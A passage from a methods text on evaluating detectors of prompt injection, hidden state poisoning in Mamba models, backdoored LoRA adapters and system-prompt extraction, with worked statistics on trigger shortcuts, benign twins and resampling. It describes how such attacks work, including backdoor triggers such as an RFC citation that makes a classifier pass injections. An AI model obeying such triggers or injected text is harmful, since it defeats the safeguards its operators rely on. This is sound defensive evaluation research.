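Benign examples need strings too. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) recognised this in *CLASP* when they built a detector for hidden state poisoning, an attack that uses short strings to make certain language models lose track of earlier text. The affected models include Mamba, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it.

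Le Mercier and colleagues started with 2,483 CVs and made three versions of each:

- The clean version has no insertion.
- The attack version has one or two of 15 attack triggers at random positions.
- The benign twin has harmless strings at exactly the same positions.

Half of the CVs received one insertion and half received two. The program rotated through the triggers, breaking ties at random or by a set rule, so that each appeared about equally often. It then reused the random seed for the benign twins, which put the harmless strings into the same files at the same points. An attack file and its twin differ only in the content of the inserted strings.

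The harmless strings imitate the form of the attack triggers. Some begin with "System:" or "Answer:", and many refer to remembering earlier text, where the attacks refer to forgetting it. A detector therefore can't succeed by flagging every insertion, every line that begins with "System:" or every insertion at a particular position. These shortcuts would all have worked if the only benign examples had been clean CVs.

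Even with the twins, the attack strings themselves remain cues. The 2,483 files contain about 3,725 attack insertions, so each of the 15 strings appears roughly 250 times, and none is on the benign list. If the training and test sets contain the same triggers, a program that searches for those 15 strings would separate the files almost perfectly. Individual words are also unevenly distributed; for example, "no" occurs in five of the 15 attack strings and in one of the benign strings.

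Le Mercier and colleagues argue that their detector cannot simply memorise the triggers, because it scores each token using only Mamba's activations at that token. Scoring tokens this way makes memorisation harder but doesn't rule it out, since those activations also depend on the preceding text through Mamba's running memory. Tests on unseen triggers give better evidence that the detector isn't relying on memorisation.

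They ran two such tests. In the first, they left out one trigger at a time. In the second, they divided the 15 triggers by attack strategy into three groups of five and left out one group at a time.

| Triggers missing from training | Document F1 | Document AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.9999 |
| One (average of 15 tests) | 96.9% | 0.988 |
| Direct commands | 94.3% | 0.993 |
| False system or error messages | 98.3% | 0.999 |
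| Control markers and claims of deletion | 82.2% | 0.904 |

Leaving out one trigger is a weak test because the test files still contain the other 14, including some worded much like the missing one. Leaving out a whole group is much closer to meeting an unfamiliar attack. The results vary widely between groups, which the average F1 of 91.6% does not show.

All the F1 scores are somewhat inflated, because Le Mercier and colleagues chose the best threshold on each test set. Anyone using the detector against new attacks would have to set the threshold beforehand. The choice of threshold cannot explain the fall in AUROC to 0.904, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

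These tests use only 15 strings, so they still cover few kinds of attack, and Le Mercier and colleagues call for a larger collection. Anyone who adds strings should group similar ones before dividing the pool. Otherwise, a random division could put a sentence in training and a slight rewording of it in the test.

### Which benign examples remove which shortcut

A benign twin can be a copy with no insertion or a copy with a harmless insertion. Kale and Vishwanath tested each type separately and found that the two types remove different shortcuts.

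The usual test for injection probes takes its attack examples from moments when an agent has just read an injection, and its benign examples from other moments in the same conversations, so the two classes differ in position and length. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as how many messages had passed and how long the latest tool output was. Without seeing any of the text, it reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 in familiar applications.

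They then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. The seven-number classifier's AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75. It fell further, to between 0.59 and 0.65, when the benign examples were "look-alikes", which contain a harmless notice in the same formatting as the attack. Clean twins are shorter than their attacks, so look-alikes, which add text of similar length, are a stricter comparison.

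Kale and Vishwanath also added the two types to their probes' training data. The table shows the median share of harmless texts that the probes flagged, for six language models in familiar applications.

| Benign examples added to training | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mainly stopped the probes from relying on position, and look-alikes mainly from relying on formatting. The close match mattered, because adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation still left 45% of clean twins flagged. Kale and Vishwanath took the notices from a pool of 80 and used half for training and half for testing, to avoid testing on familiar sentences.

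Kale and Vishwanath's training look-alikes, however, all used the same attack template, while the attacks used six. When they put the harmless notices into two of the other templates, the finished probes flagged 49% of them, compared with 11% for the template that had appeared with harmless content in training. Benign examples therefore need strings from every template in the benchmark, because covering only the most common one leaves the others as cues.

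A similar problem can arise with length. In an early version of their paired dataset, Szczepaniak and colleagues compared isolated payloads of about 20 words with benign documents of about 120 words, so a classifier could succeed by measuring length. They corrected this by placing each payload inside a document, but always at the midpoint, which makes its position predictable. Placing payloads at random positions, as in *CLASP*, avoids this.

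### Repeating the word audit

The final audit should treat the finished benchmark as if someone else had built it, because generated examples can contain regularities that are not visible in any individual pool. In *PIDS-Bench*, for instance, the texts derived from templates raised the scores of both the fine-tuned language models and the word counter. Without these texts, DistilBERT's F1 falls from 0.983 to 0.974.

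Kale and Vishwanath trained a word-counting classifier on the latest tool output. Adding their matched benign examples to its training data cut the share of look-alikes it flagged in familiar applications from 81% to 4%. But it still separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as their probe did. A clean twin has no inserted text, so almost any word in the injection can distinguish the attack from its twin. The audit should therefore report a separate lexical floor for each type of benign example.

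In cross-validation, an attack and its matched twin must stay in the same fold because they share most of their words. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier learns to associate their shared words with the wrong label for the test example. Its AUROC can then fall below 0.5, and the benchmark will appear to have fewer word cues than it has.

### A miniature benchmark

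A benchmark with four attacks and four benign texts is enough to show the effect of each step. In the table, X stands for any content that makes a text an attack, and O for any harmless content. Both stand for sentences whose wording varies, so a keyword rule cannot search for them. Each trigger is a meaningless pair of a colour and a fruit.

| Surrounding text | Attack, fixed trigger | Attack, randomised trigger | Matched benign twin |
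|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrives on Monday. | blue pear X | pink kiwi X | pink kiwi O |
| The meeting is in room 4. | blue pear X | gold fig X | gold fig O |
| The invoice is attached. | blue pear X | white grape X | white grape O |
| The lift is out of order. | blue pear X | black cherry X | black cherry O |

At first, the benign examples contain the surrounding text and O but no trigger. A rule that searches for "blue pear" finds it in all four attacks (c = 1) and in no benign texts (b = 0), so its AUROC is (1 + 1 − 0)/2 = 1.

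Now suppose the builder uses four triggers in both training and test: "blue pear", "red plum", "green lime" and "grey peach". Each appears in one test attack. The rule that searches for "blue pear" catches one attack in four, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.25 − 0)/2 = 0.625. But a detector could memorise all four triggers during training, and a rule that searches for any of them still has an AUROC of 1.

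The randomised triggers in the table come from a held-out pool instead. Neither rule flags anything, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. But a broader rule that flags any colour followed by a fruit still catches every attack and no benign text, so its AUROC is 1. Mateos Salles and colleagues found the same weakness with varied dates.

Finally, the builder replaces the original benign texts with the matched twins. The broader rule now flags all eight texts, so c = 1 and b = 1, and its AUROC is (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

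| Version of the benchmark | "Blue pear" | Any of the four training triggers | Any colour and fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four triggers, shared by training and test | 0.625 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Held-out triggers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Held-out triggers and benign twins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last version, each trigger and each surrounding sentence appears once in an attack and once in a benign text, so a detector can do better than chance only by using a difference between X and O. In a real benchmark, X and O may still differ in vocabulary or style.

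## How to compare scores on fixed and randomised triggers

An evaluator can measure how much a fixed trigger has raised a detector's score by running the detector on two versions of the same benchmark. Every attack in the fixed version contains the same trigger, while each attack in the randomised version contains a string from a held-out pool. The gap between the scores, fixed minus randomised, measures the increase.

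### Changing only the trigger

Everything except the trigger has to stay the same between the fixed and randomised versions of the benchmark. Each payload should appear in both versions, at the same position in the same carrier text, such as an email or a CV. Both versions should also have the same benign texts, so that any change in AUROC comes from the attacks.

The evaluator should set the detector's threshold on separate data and use it for both versions. The false-positive rate is then identical in the two versions, and any drop in recall is easy to see. Choosing the best threshold for each test set, as Le Mercier and colleagues did for their F1 scores, can hide part of the drop, because a lower threshold catches some of the missed attacks but also produces more false positives.

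The detector must also stay the same. Retraining it on randomised triggers before the second test would instead test whether a detector can learn the task without the shortcut.

Backdoor tests cannot meet all these conditions, because a backdoored model responds only to its own trigger. The evaluator has to train new models for each new trigger and keep the base model, the hidden behaviour and the rest of the training the same. When EleutherAI went from two names to 32, it also changed other parts of the training.

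### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the attacks that use the fixed trigger and 70% of those that use randomised triggers. The 20-point gap suggests that the detector relied on the fixed string, but the new triggers may also be harder to detect for another reason, such as their length, or some of the new attacks may no longer work.

An evaluator who can train the detector can separate its reliance on a trigger from the trigger's difficulty by training two copies, each with a different trigger, and testing both copies on both triggers. The table gives invented recall figures for this setup.

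| Detector | Tested with trigger A | Tested with trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with trigger A | 98% | 70% |
| Trained with trigger B | 74% | 90% |

The detector trained with trigger A scores 28 points lower on B, and the one trained with B scores 16 points lower on A. The average loss, 22 points, is the effect of familiarity. Trigger B is also harder, since the two detectors average 86% on A and 80% on B. This 6-point difference adds 6 points to the first detector's loss and subtracts 6 from the second's. The calculation assumes that B's extra difficulty is the same for both detectors.

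If outsiders cannot retrain a commercial detector, the evaluator can run the same comparison on another detector that was never trained on the fixed trigger. A similar gap between that detector's scores would suggest that the randomised triggers are harder than the fixed one.

The evaluator has to run the attacks without the detector to find out whether they still work. Suppose only 70 of 100 randomised attacks succeed, and the detector flags 63 of those and 7 of the 30 failures. Its recall is 70% on all the attacks but 90% on the working ones, the same as with the fixed trigger. The 70% figure is still relevant if the benchmark is meant to include failed attempts. But if the detector looks for a change in the model's behaviour, a failed attack may not produce one.

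Failed attacks are a particular problem in backdoor tests. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that some trigger strings activate a backdoor less reliably than others, even with the same method. If a backdoor never worked, a benchmark that labels models by how they were trained would count it as an error when a detector correctly found no working backdoor.

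### Counting triggers as well as examples

A benchmark that uses the same trigger in all 1,000 of its attacks tests many payloads but only one of the triggers its builder could have chosen. If that trigger happens to be easy to detect, the overall score will be too high, and adding another 1,000 attacks with the same trigger won't correct it.

With several triggers, the precision of the score depends on how similar the results are within each trigger. Let n be the number of attacks, m the number per trigger and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks with the same trigger. Each attack shares its trigger with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of independent examples is therefore

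n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the trigger makes no difference and n_eff equals n. If ρ is 1, all attacks with the same trigger have the same outcome, and n_eff is the number of triggers.

With 20 triggers, 50 attacks per trigger and a ρ of 0.3, n_eff is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 64. For a detector with 80% recall, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 independent attacks. A ρ of 0.3 is fairly high. At 80% recall, it means the standard deviation of recall across triggers is about 22 points.

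More triggers help far more than more attacks per trigger:

| Triggers | Attacks per trigger | Total attacks | Effective examples (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

With one trigger, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ, because that requires comparing results across triggers. The same formula applies to the near-copies in AdvBench if each group of similar requests counts as a cluster.

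Correlation of this kind is large in some ordinary language-model tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

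### Resampling by trigger

A bootstrap confidence interval estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. For a benchmark with 20 triggers, the evaluator should draw whole triggers:

1. Draw 20 triggers at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the attacks that belong to each drawn trigger, together with any matched benign twins. Count them twice if the trigger comes up twice.
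3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing individual attacks instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

The interval for the gap between the two scores should be calculated from the difference in each payload's results between the two versions. Miller recommends such paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions, and the calculation also works for two versions of a benchmark. If the results in both versions have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. The interval accounts for the choice of randomised triggers but not the choice of the fixed one, which is appropriate when the aim is to measure how much one particular string inflated a published score.

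Twenty triggers are still few, so a bootstrap over them probably gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow, though it is much better than one that ignores the triggers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small benchmarks for which they knew the true score. Even with 100 independent questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and with little data the standard correction for clusters did not fix this. For clustered data, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the variation between clusters.

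### The worst trigger

An average can hide a trigger that the detector always misses. *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that control robots, tested a filter that removes words if the rest of the sentence becomes more predictable without them. The test used four types of trigger, with 37 prompts each. At its most aggressive setting, the filter removed at least part of the trigger in 56.8% of the prompts. But it missed every trigger of one type at every setting, so its average on the other three types was about 76%. The most aggressive setting was also impractical, because it altered 94.6% of the clean prompts.

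An attacker who can try several triggers will choose one that works, so the worst result matters more for security than the average. The worst result is also more sensitive to chance. If a detector has a true recall of 80% on each of 20 triggers, and the test has 50 attacks per trigger, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 69%. The evaluator should therefore retest the apparent worst trigger on new payloads before concluding that it is unusually hard to detect.

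Averaging scores over several triggers is better than using one. *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in models trained on human preferences, did this for one of its baselines by training several models with different randomly chosen phrases. Reporting the result for each phrase as well would show how much the scores depended on the choice of phrase.

### Different results with a second trigger

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how misleading a single trigger can be. It studies LoRA adapters, which are sets of LoRA weights that people share for download. In the main experiments, the adapters make the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 classify prompts as injections or benign. With a backdoored adapter, the model classifies injections as benign when the trigger comes before them.

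Most of the study uses the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Lelle then repeated part of the study with a phrase claiming an administrator's authorisation. The repeat used six adapters, three with the backdoor and three without, from three random starting points. The table shows the share of injections that the backdoored adapters classified as benign after different opening phrases.

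| Opening phrase | Citation trigger (one adapter) | Authorisation trigger (three adapters) |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's own trigger | 1.00 | 0.72–0.90 |
| Variants of that trigger | 0.98 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Citations of other technical authorities | 0.16–0.20 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Random rare phrases | 0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |

The model had mainly learned to respond to "RFC" in the citation trigger, so other RFC citations also activated the backdoor. For the authorisation trigger, it responded to a combination of several words, and almost nothing except close variants had any effect. The clearest evidence of this difference comes from the citations of other authorities, because the variants were not equivalent for the two triggers.

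The authorisation trigger also worked less reliably on the full set of test injections, averaging 0.794. Lelle compares this with 1.000 for the citation trigger over three training runs, but the detailed results seem to include only one run at that setting. In the nearest setting with three runs, the average was 0.939. With so few runs, part of the difference may be chance.

Changing the trigger affected detection more. Lelle's detector tries a list of opening phrases and records how often each one makes the adapter accept an injection. One of its two statistics is the highest rate minus the average rate. For the citation trigger, this statistic perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones if the list contained any RFC citations. Without them, the AUROC was 0.908, and the detector still caught 25 of the 30 with no false alarms.

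For the authorisation trigger, the same statistic failed when the list contained no related phrases. The three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one scored 0.029. Treating the earlier 30 adapters as independent gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 93% for the share caught. But all 30 had the same trigger, so the interval does not show how well the statistic works on other triggers, such as the authorisation one.

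The detector's other statistic, the average rate, did better. It was 0.008 to 0.019 for the three backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. Lelle counts two of the three as caught and one as borderline, using a threshold from a list that included RFC citations. The threshold for lists without RFC citations, 0.006, would have caught all three. But a comparison with only one clean adapter gives little evidence about false alarms.

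Two triggers are enough to show that the earlier conclusions don't hold in general, but not to explain why. The authorisation trigger is longer, uses more common words and has a different meaning, and any of these differences could be the reason. The results also depend on the base model. After training with the citation trigger, a small Llama model responded mainly to openings that begin with "per", including a meaningless phrase that starts with "perfunctory". An evaluator who changes the base model therefore has to repeat the comparison.

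### LeakGauge and unseen templates

LeakGauge, the detector in *The Model's Tell*, gives a more encouraging result. It detects attempts to extract hidden text by adding a sentence like "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the end of the input and measuring the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a score.

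The researchers collected 83 attack templates from two sources and reserved 30% of the templates and 30% of the hidden texts for testing. They tested 11 models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows the lowest result among these models when the hidden text was a system prompt. The last column is for a variant that uses the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens instead of the added sentence.

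| Hidden text | Attack templates | Examples | LeakGauge F1 | LeakGauge AUROC | Variant AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 3,197 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| New | Familiar | 6,912 | 0.908 | 0.947 | 0.939 |
| Familiar | New | 7,104 | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.557 |
| New | New | 3,072 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.545 |

The variant scores as well as LeakGauge on familiar templates, but on new ones its lowest AUROC falls almost to chance, while LeakGauge's hardly changes. The new templates are therefore different enough to expose a detector that depends on the old wording, and LeakGauge shows little sign of doing so.

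When the hidden text was retrieved documents, the lowest F1 with new texts and new templates was 0.940. Attacks make up two-thirds of that test set, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.80, compared with about 0.68 for system prompts. As in *CLASP*, the F1 scores use the best threshold for each test set. At a false-positive rate of 5%, LeakGauge caught at least 87.1% of the attacks in every test.

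The number of templates limits the precision of these results. The 1,600 attacks in the hardest system-prompt test are consistent with a design of 25 new templates, each applied to 64 hidden prompts. If ρ were 0.3, they would give only as much precision as about 80 independent attacks. The researchers averaged five training runs, but repeated training does not add templates. A random split can also leave similar templates in both the training and test sets. In a stricter test on one Llama model, they trained LeakGauge on templates from one source and tested it on those from the other, where its AUROC was 0.996.

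*The Model's Tell* also reports two controls. The random-label control shuffled the labels before training, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.50, with a maximum of 0.531. This is good evidence against a fault that leaks the answers into the test. The paper also presents it as evidence that the detector found a genuine sign of leakage, but it can't establish that. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and any cue, so a detector that relied entirely on a fixed trigger would also fall to 0.50.

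The unrelated-suffix control is more informative. The researchers replaced the added sentence with "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together" and retrained the detector for nine of the models. In the hardest test, the AUROC fell by about 0.18 on average and by up to 0.339, so the meaning of the sentence matters. But the AUROC was still between 0.642 and 0.830, so some of the signal doesn't depend on the sentence and may come from general differences between attacks and benign queries.

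Those differences are probably large, because the benign queries in the system-prompt tests are ordinary questions from the Natural Questions dataset. When the benign queries were instead 550 requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to reproduce an email exactly, the AUROC was about 0.90 for both models tested. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of these requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2% with GLM-5.2.

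### What a benchmark paper should report

- the number of triggers and templates, as well as the number of examples;
- how the builder chose the triggers and divided them between training and test;
- the scores on the fixed and randomised versions, with the same payloads, carrier texts, benign texts and threshold;
- the share of attacks that work in each version, and recall on the working attacks;
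- a confidence interval for the gap, resampled by trigger;
- the mean score, the score for each trigger, and a repeat test of the worst one;
- the false-positive rate on benign texts that contain the same triggers.

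## What randomised triggers leave in place

Drawing a trigger at random changes only the trigger. A detector may still be able to use the oddness of the string, the sentence around it, differences between the documents in each class, or the names of the people and companies involved.

### Random strings are surprising

A language model gives each token a probability, p, based on the text before it. The token's surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. A filter can average the surprise over each short run of neighbouring tokens and flag the text if any average exceeds a threshold.

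Suppose a builder puts eight random lower-case letters in each attack. There are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) equally likely strings, so their average surprise under any model is at least 8 × log₂ 26, or about 37.6 bits. If an ordinary word in the same email has a surprise of about 8 bits, the string stands out. The filter can detect the string without having seen it before, so holding out a pool of strings for the test makes no difference. Adding more random letters makes the strings easier to find.

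Triggers made of ordinary words are less conspicuous, but they may not fit their surroundings. "Pink kiwi" is surprising after "The parcel arrives on Monday", although both words are common. Harmless text also contains surprising items, such as surnames and order numbers. This may be one reason why the word-removing filter tested in *TrapVLA* altered nearly all clean prompts at its most aggressive setting. Benign twins remove unusualness as a cue if their strings are as unusual as the triggers.

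Some real attacks contain gibberish, so surprise can be useful evidence in practice. In a benchmark, that evidence is spurious if the gibberish is there only because the builder needed a random string.

### The sentence around the trigger

Randomising the trigger in a sentence leaves the rest of the sentence as a cue. In *AgentDrift*, 12.9% of the injected texts contain "must be forwarded to" and 8.5% contain "within 10 minutes to". Replacing every attacker's address with a random one would probably break up the four-word sequence found in a quarter of the injected texts, because its words seem to come from an address, but it would not affect the two phrases above.

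Each phrase is a weak cue by itself, but a detector can combine many of them. Even if no benign text contained "must be forwarded to", a rule based only on this phrase would have an AUROC of 0.56.

### A detector trained on emails and generated attacks

DeFuse, the detector that Szczepaniak and colleagues trained on their generator's explosive prompts, illustrates how differences in source and length remain when triggers are randomised. It cuts a document into overlapping 15-word windows and uses fastText to turn the words in each window into a list of numbers. A linear classifier then scores each window, and the highest score becomes the document's score.

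The training data consists of bare generated prompts and raw Enron emails, so the two classes differ in author, format and subject as well as in whether they contain an attack.

DeFuse reached an AUROC of 0.9994 and caught 99.6% of explosive prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the data behind these figures. One passage describes retraining DeFuse on a corpus with benign texts from eight sources, another describes training with Enron alone, and an appendix says that DeFuse was never evaluated on the eight-source corpus.

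Whichever account is right, the score shows that DeFuse almost always ranks this generator's attacks above ordinary documents. Enron's style alone cannot explain this, because DeFuse also had an AUROC of at least 0.9996 in each test on text it had not seen in training. For these tests, Szczepaniak and colleagues inserted attacks into 100-word extracts from Hillary Clinton's emails, Wikipedia, web pages and government reports, and each test took its attack and benign texts from the same source.

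The score does not show that DeFuse recognises a harmful conditional instruction in someone else's words. A comparison of ways to represent the text suggests that DeFuse relies heavily on vocabulary. With the same kind of classifier, fastText reached 0.9997, while three models designed to represent whole-sentence meaning reached between 0.990 and 0.997. GloVe, which like fastText represents individual words, reached only 0.959. Szczepaniak and colleagues describe only fastText as fitted to the training texts, so it probably benefited from learning the generator's vocabulary.

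DeFuse is therefore close to a word-counting classifier, and its AUROC is best treated as an estimate of the lexical floor. A more demanding test would fill the same templates with harmless requests, such as "when the client says yes, send the contract". A detector that flagged every such request could still score 0.9994 if the benign texts contained almost no requests of this kind.

Szczepaniak and colleagues themselves call DeFuse a surface-form detector, and acknowledge that they have not tested it against attackers who reword the condition to avoid detection. They also report that it needs different thresholds for documents of different lengths:

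| Words in document | AUROC | Benign documents flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% |

The detector is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer document because it checks more windows. If each window has a probability p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a document with N windows is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a p of 1% and 400 windows, about the number in a 2,000-word document, that probability is 98%. The formula is only approximate because neighbouring windows share words and so are not independent.

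In mixed traffic, a long harmless report can score higher than a short attack. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because each row compares documents of the same length. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold on Enron emails and applied it to full-length documents, DeFuse flagged 5.8% of benign Enron emails, 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports.

The static score was also a poor guide to protection in use. In AgentDojo, an undefended Llama model carried out 34.3% of the explosive prompts. DeFuse reduced this only to 25.8% at a target false-positive rate of 1%. It scored 4.5% of the harmless tool outputs at 0.9999 or higher, so the researchers could not get close to the target and used a much stricter threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.10%. With a 5% false-positive rate, only 3.0% of the attacks succeeded.

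### Source cues in matched data

Using the same sources for both classes does not guarantee that a detector will ignore the source. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained other detectors on the eight-source corpus, in which attacks and benign texts come from the same collections. After one pass through the training data, PromptGuard 2 flagged no benign Wikipedia texts. After three passes, it flagged 47.2% of them but no more than 3% of the benign texts from any other source.

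Its overall F1 rose from 0.934 to 0.941 over the same period, so a developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have chosen the one that failed on Wikipedia. PIGuard, another fine-tuned detector, flagged 39.2% of the benign Wikipedia texts. A probe with only 4,097 trained parameters flagged 0.3%, which suggests that the training data did not make this mistake inevitable. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the mistake to fine-tuning the full models, but they compared only three detectors, so other differences between the detectors could also be responsible.

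The probe had a different problem before retraining. The share of benign texts it flagged ranged from 0% for Wikipedia to 97.6% for Alpaca, a collection of instructions to chatbots. It apparently responded to any instruction in the document, whether or not an attacker had planted it.

### Environments that reveal the label

Each record in *AgentDrift* is set in an invented environment with a named user, a company and several contacts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's lookup, which uses only these names, works much better in some domains than in others. The table's last column gives the accuracy of always guessing that no attack succeeded, calculated from the number of records in each category.

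| Domain | Environment lookup | Always guessing "no successful attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 98.2% | 53.8% |
| Banking | 96.9% | 65.4% |
| Coding | 96.2% | 53.8% |
| Web | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Email | 47.7% | 53.8% |

The cause was a scheduling accident. Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated each domain with six jobs, one for each type of record. The first job to finish its list of environments was supposed to save it for the others. In four domains, several jobs started before a list was available and created their own, so most environments there belong to a single type of record. The email jobs started late enough to share one list of 47 environments, so the lookup was useless there.

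Randomising the attackers' addresses would not change any of these figures, because the lookup ignores the injected text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names with placeholders that preserve relationships, such as "colleague" or "outside address", so a detector could still check whether an agent is sending data outside the company. Alternatively, evaluators can make sure no environment appears in both training and test data.

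Suspicious keywords appear in 97.3% of hard negatives, 71.0% of successful attacks and 23.9% of ordinary benign records. A rule that flags any record containing one therefore has an AUROC of 0.74 for separating attacks from ordinary benign records, but only 0.37 for separating them from hard negatives. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the opposite rule works better than chance, so a detector could distinguish attacks from hard negatives to some extent by treating the absence of suspicious words as a sign of attack.

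The hard negatives also misled the language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to check their data. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500, often for containing suspicious content, which hard negatives are meant to contain. People who checked 1,200 records across all categories found 99.6% of the labels correct. Anyone who let the model remove examples it judged mislabelled would have lost nearly all the hard negatives.

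Position and length are further cues in this dataset. The injected text appears at the second step in 57.6% of the records that contain one, so always guessing that step would locate most injections. Tool outputs with an injection average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all tool outputs. When the agent resists an attack, it explains why in an average of 54 words, while its thoughts are usually only about 80 characters long. A detector could therefore recognise many failed attacks by looking for a long thought.

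Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier with six features, including record length, keywords and whether the agent contacted an outside address. It caught 88.0% of the attacks that took over the rest of the task, but only 8.2% of those the agent recovered from. They conclude that keyword shortcuts cannot solve the benchmark. That holds for the six features they chose, but the lookup shows that a different shortcut works well.

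### Can a builder balance everything?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing every correlation between words and labels is neither achievable nor desirable. They begin with four training examples for judging sentiment:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

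Each word appears once in a positive and once in a negative example, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can still memorise word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it would label "not very good" as positive too.

Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but also information that the model needs. If "not good" were positive as often as negative, a model could no longer learn what it means from the examples. If a builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the text predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

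Their second objection is that some correlations are worth learning. People use default assumptions when context is missing. For example, they assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, though the gift may be unwelcome. A model without such defaults would be worse at understanding language, even if it made fewer mistakes on unusual examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have good reason to remove.

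These arguments are about training data and are weaker against a balanced test. A developer can train a detector on natural text, with all its correlations, and use a balanced test to measure how much the detector relies on those correlations. The builder of a detection benchmark can also balance only the features that should not determine the label (the trigger, the names and the surrounding document) and leave the requested action unbalanced, because it is what the detector should judge. Making that distinction requires knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein argued in the dispute over spurious cues.

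Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. They recommend adding more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and letting models abstain when the context is insufficient. For example, they gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model was 99.99% confident that the review was positive, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the movie. Similarly, a detector that finds a familiar attack phrase in an unclear context could flag the text for human review.

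### The case against adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering is an automatic alternative to balancing. The builder runs a model on candidate examples and keeps the ones it gets wrong, which removes examples that simple cues make easy. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that this doesn't make the result a valid test. Filtering can remove whole skills from the test if the filtering model already has them, and it can reward models for differing from that model even if they are no better.

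Suppose a filtering model gets 80 of 100 examples right, and the builder keeps the other 20 as the test. A second model also gets 80 right but makes its 20 mistakes on different examples. The second model scores 100% on the filtered test and the first scores zero, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

Filtering can also reverse a cue, so that it predicts the opposite label. Gururangan and colleagues saw the same problem in deleting easy items. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of 1,000 attacks and 2% of 1,000 benign texts, and the builder removes every example that a search for the phrase classifies correctly. This leaves 200 attacks without the phrase and 20 benign texts with it. On these remaining examples, a detector that flags every text without the phrase has an AUROC of 1. Real filtering models are more complicated, but a builder who uses a word counter as the filter risks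 a weaker version of the same effect.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested filtering with 18 models on four language-understanding datasets. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%.

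The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Some change is expected, because small differences can alter the order when all the scores are close. But filtering also hurt models more when they shared a base model with the filter, and it kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues do not reject filtering, but their results are a reason to be careful about ranking detectors on filtered data.

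### Pairs, sources and private tests

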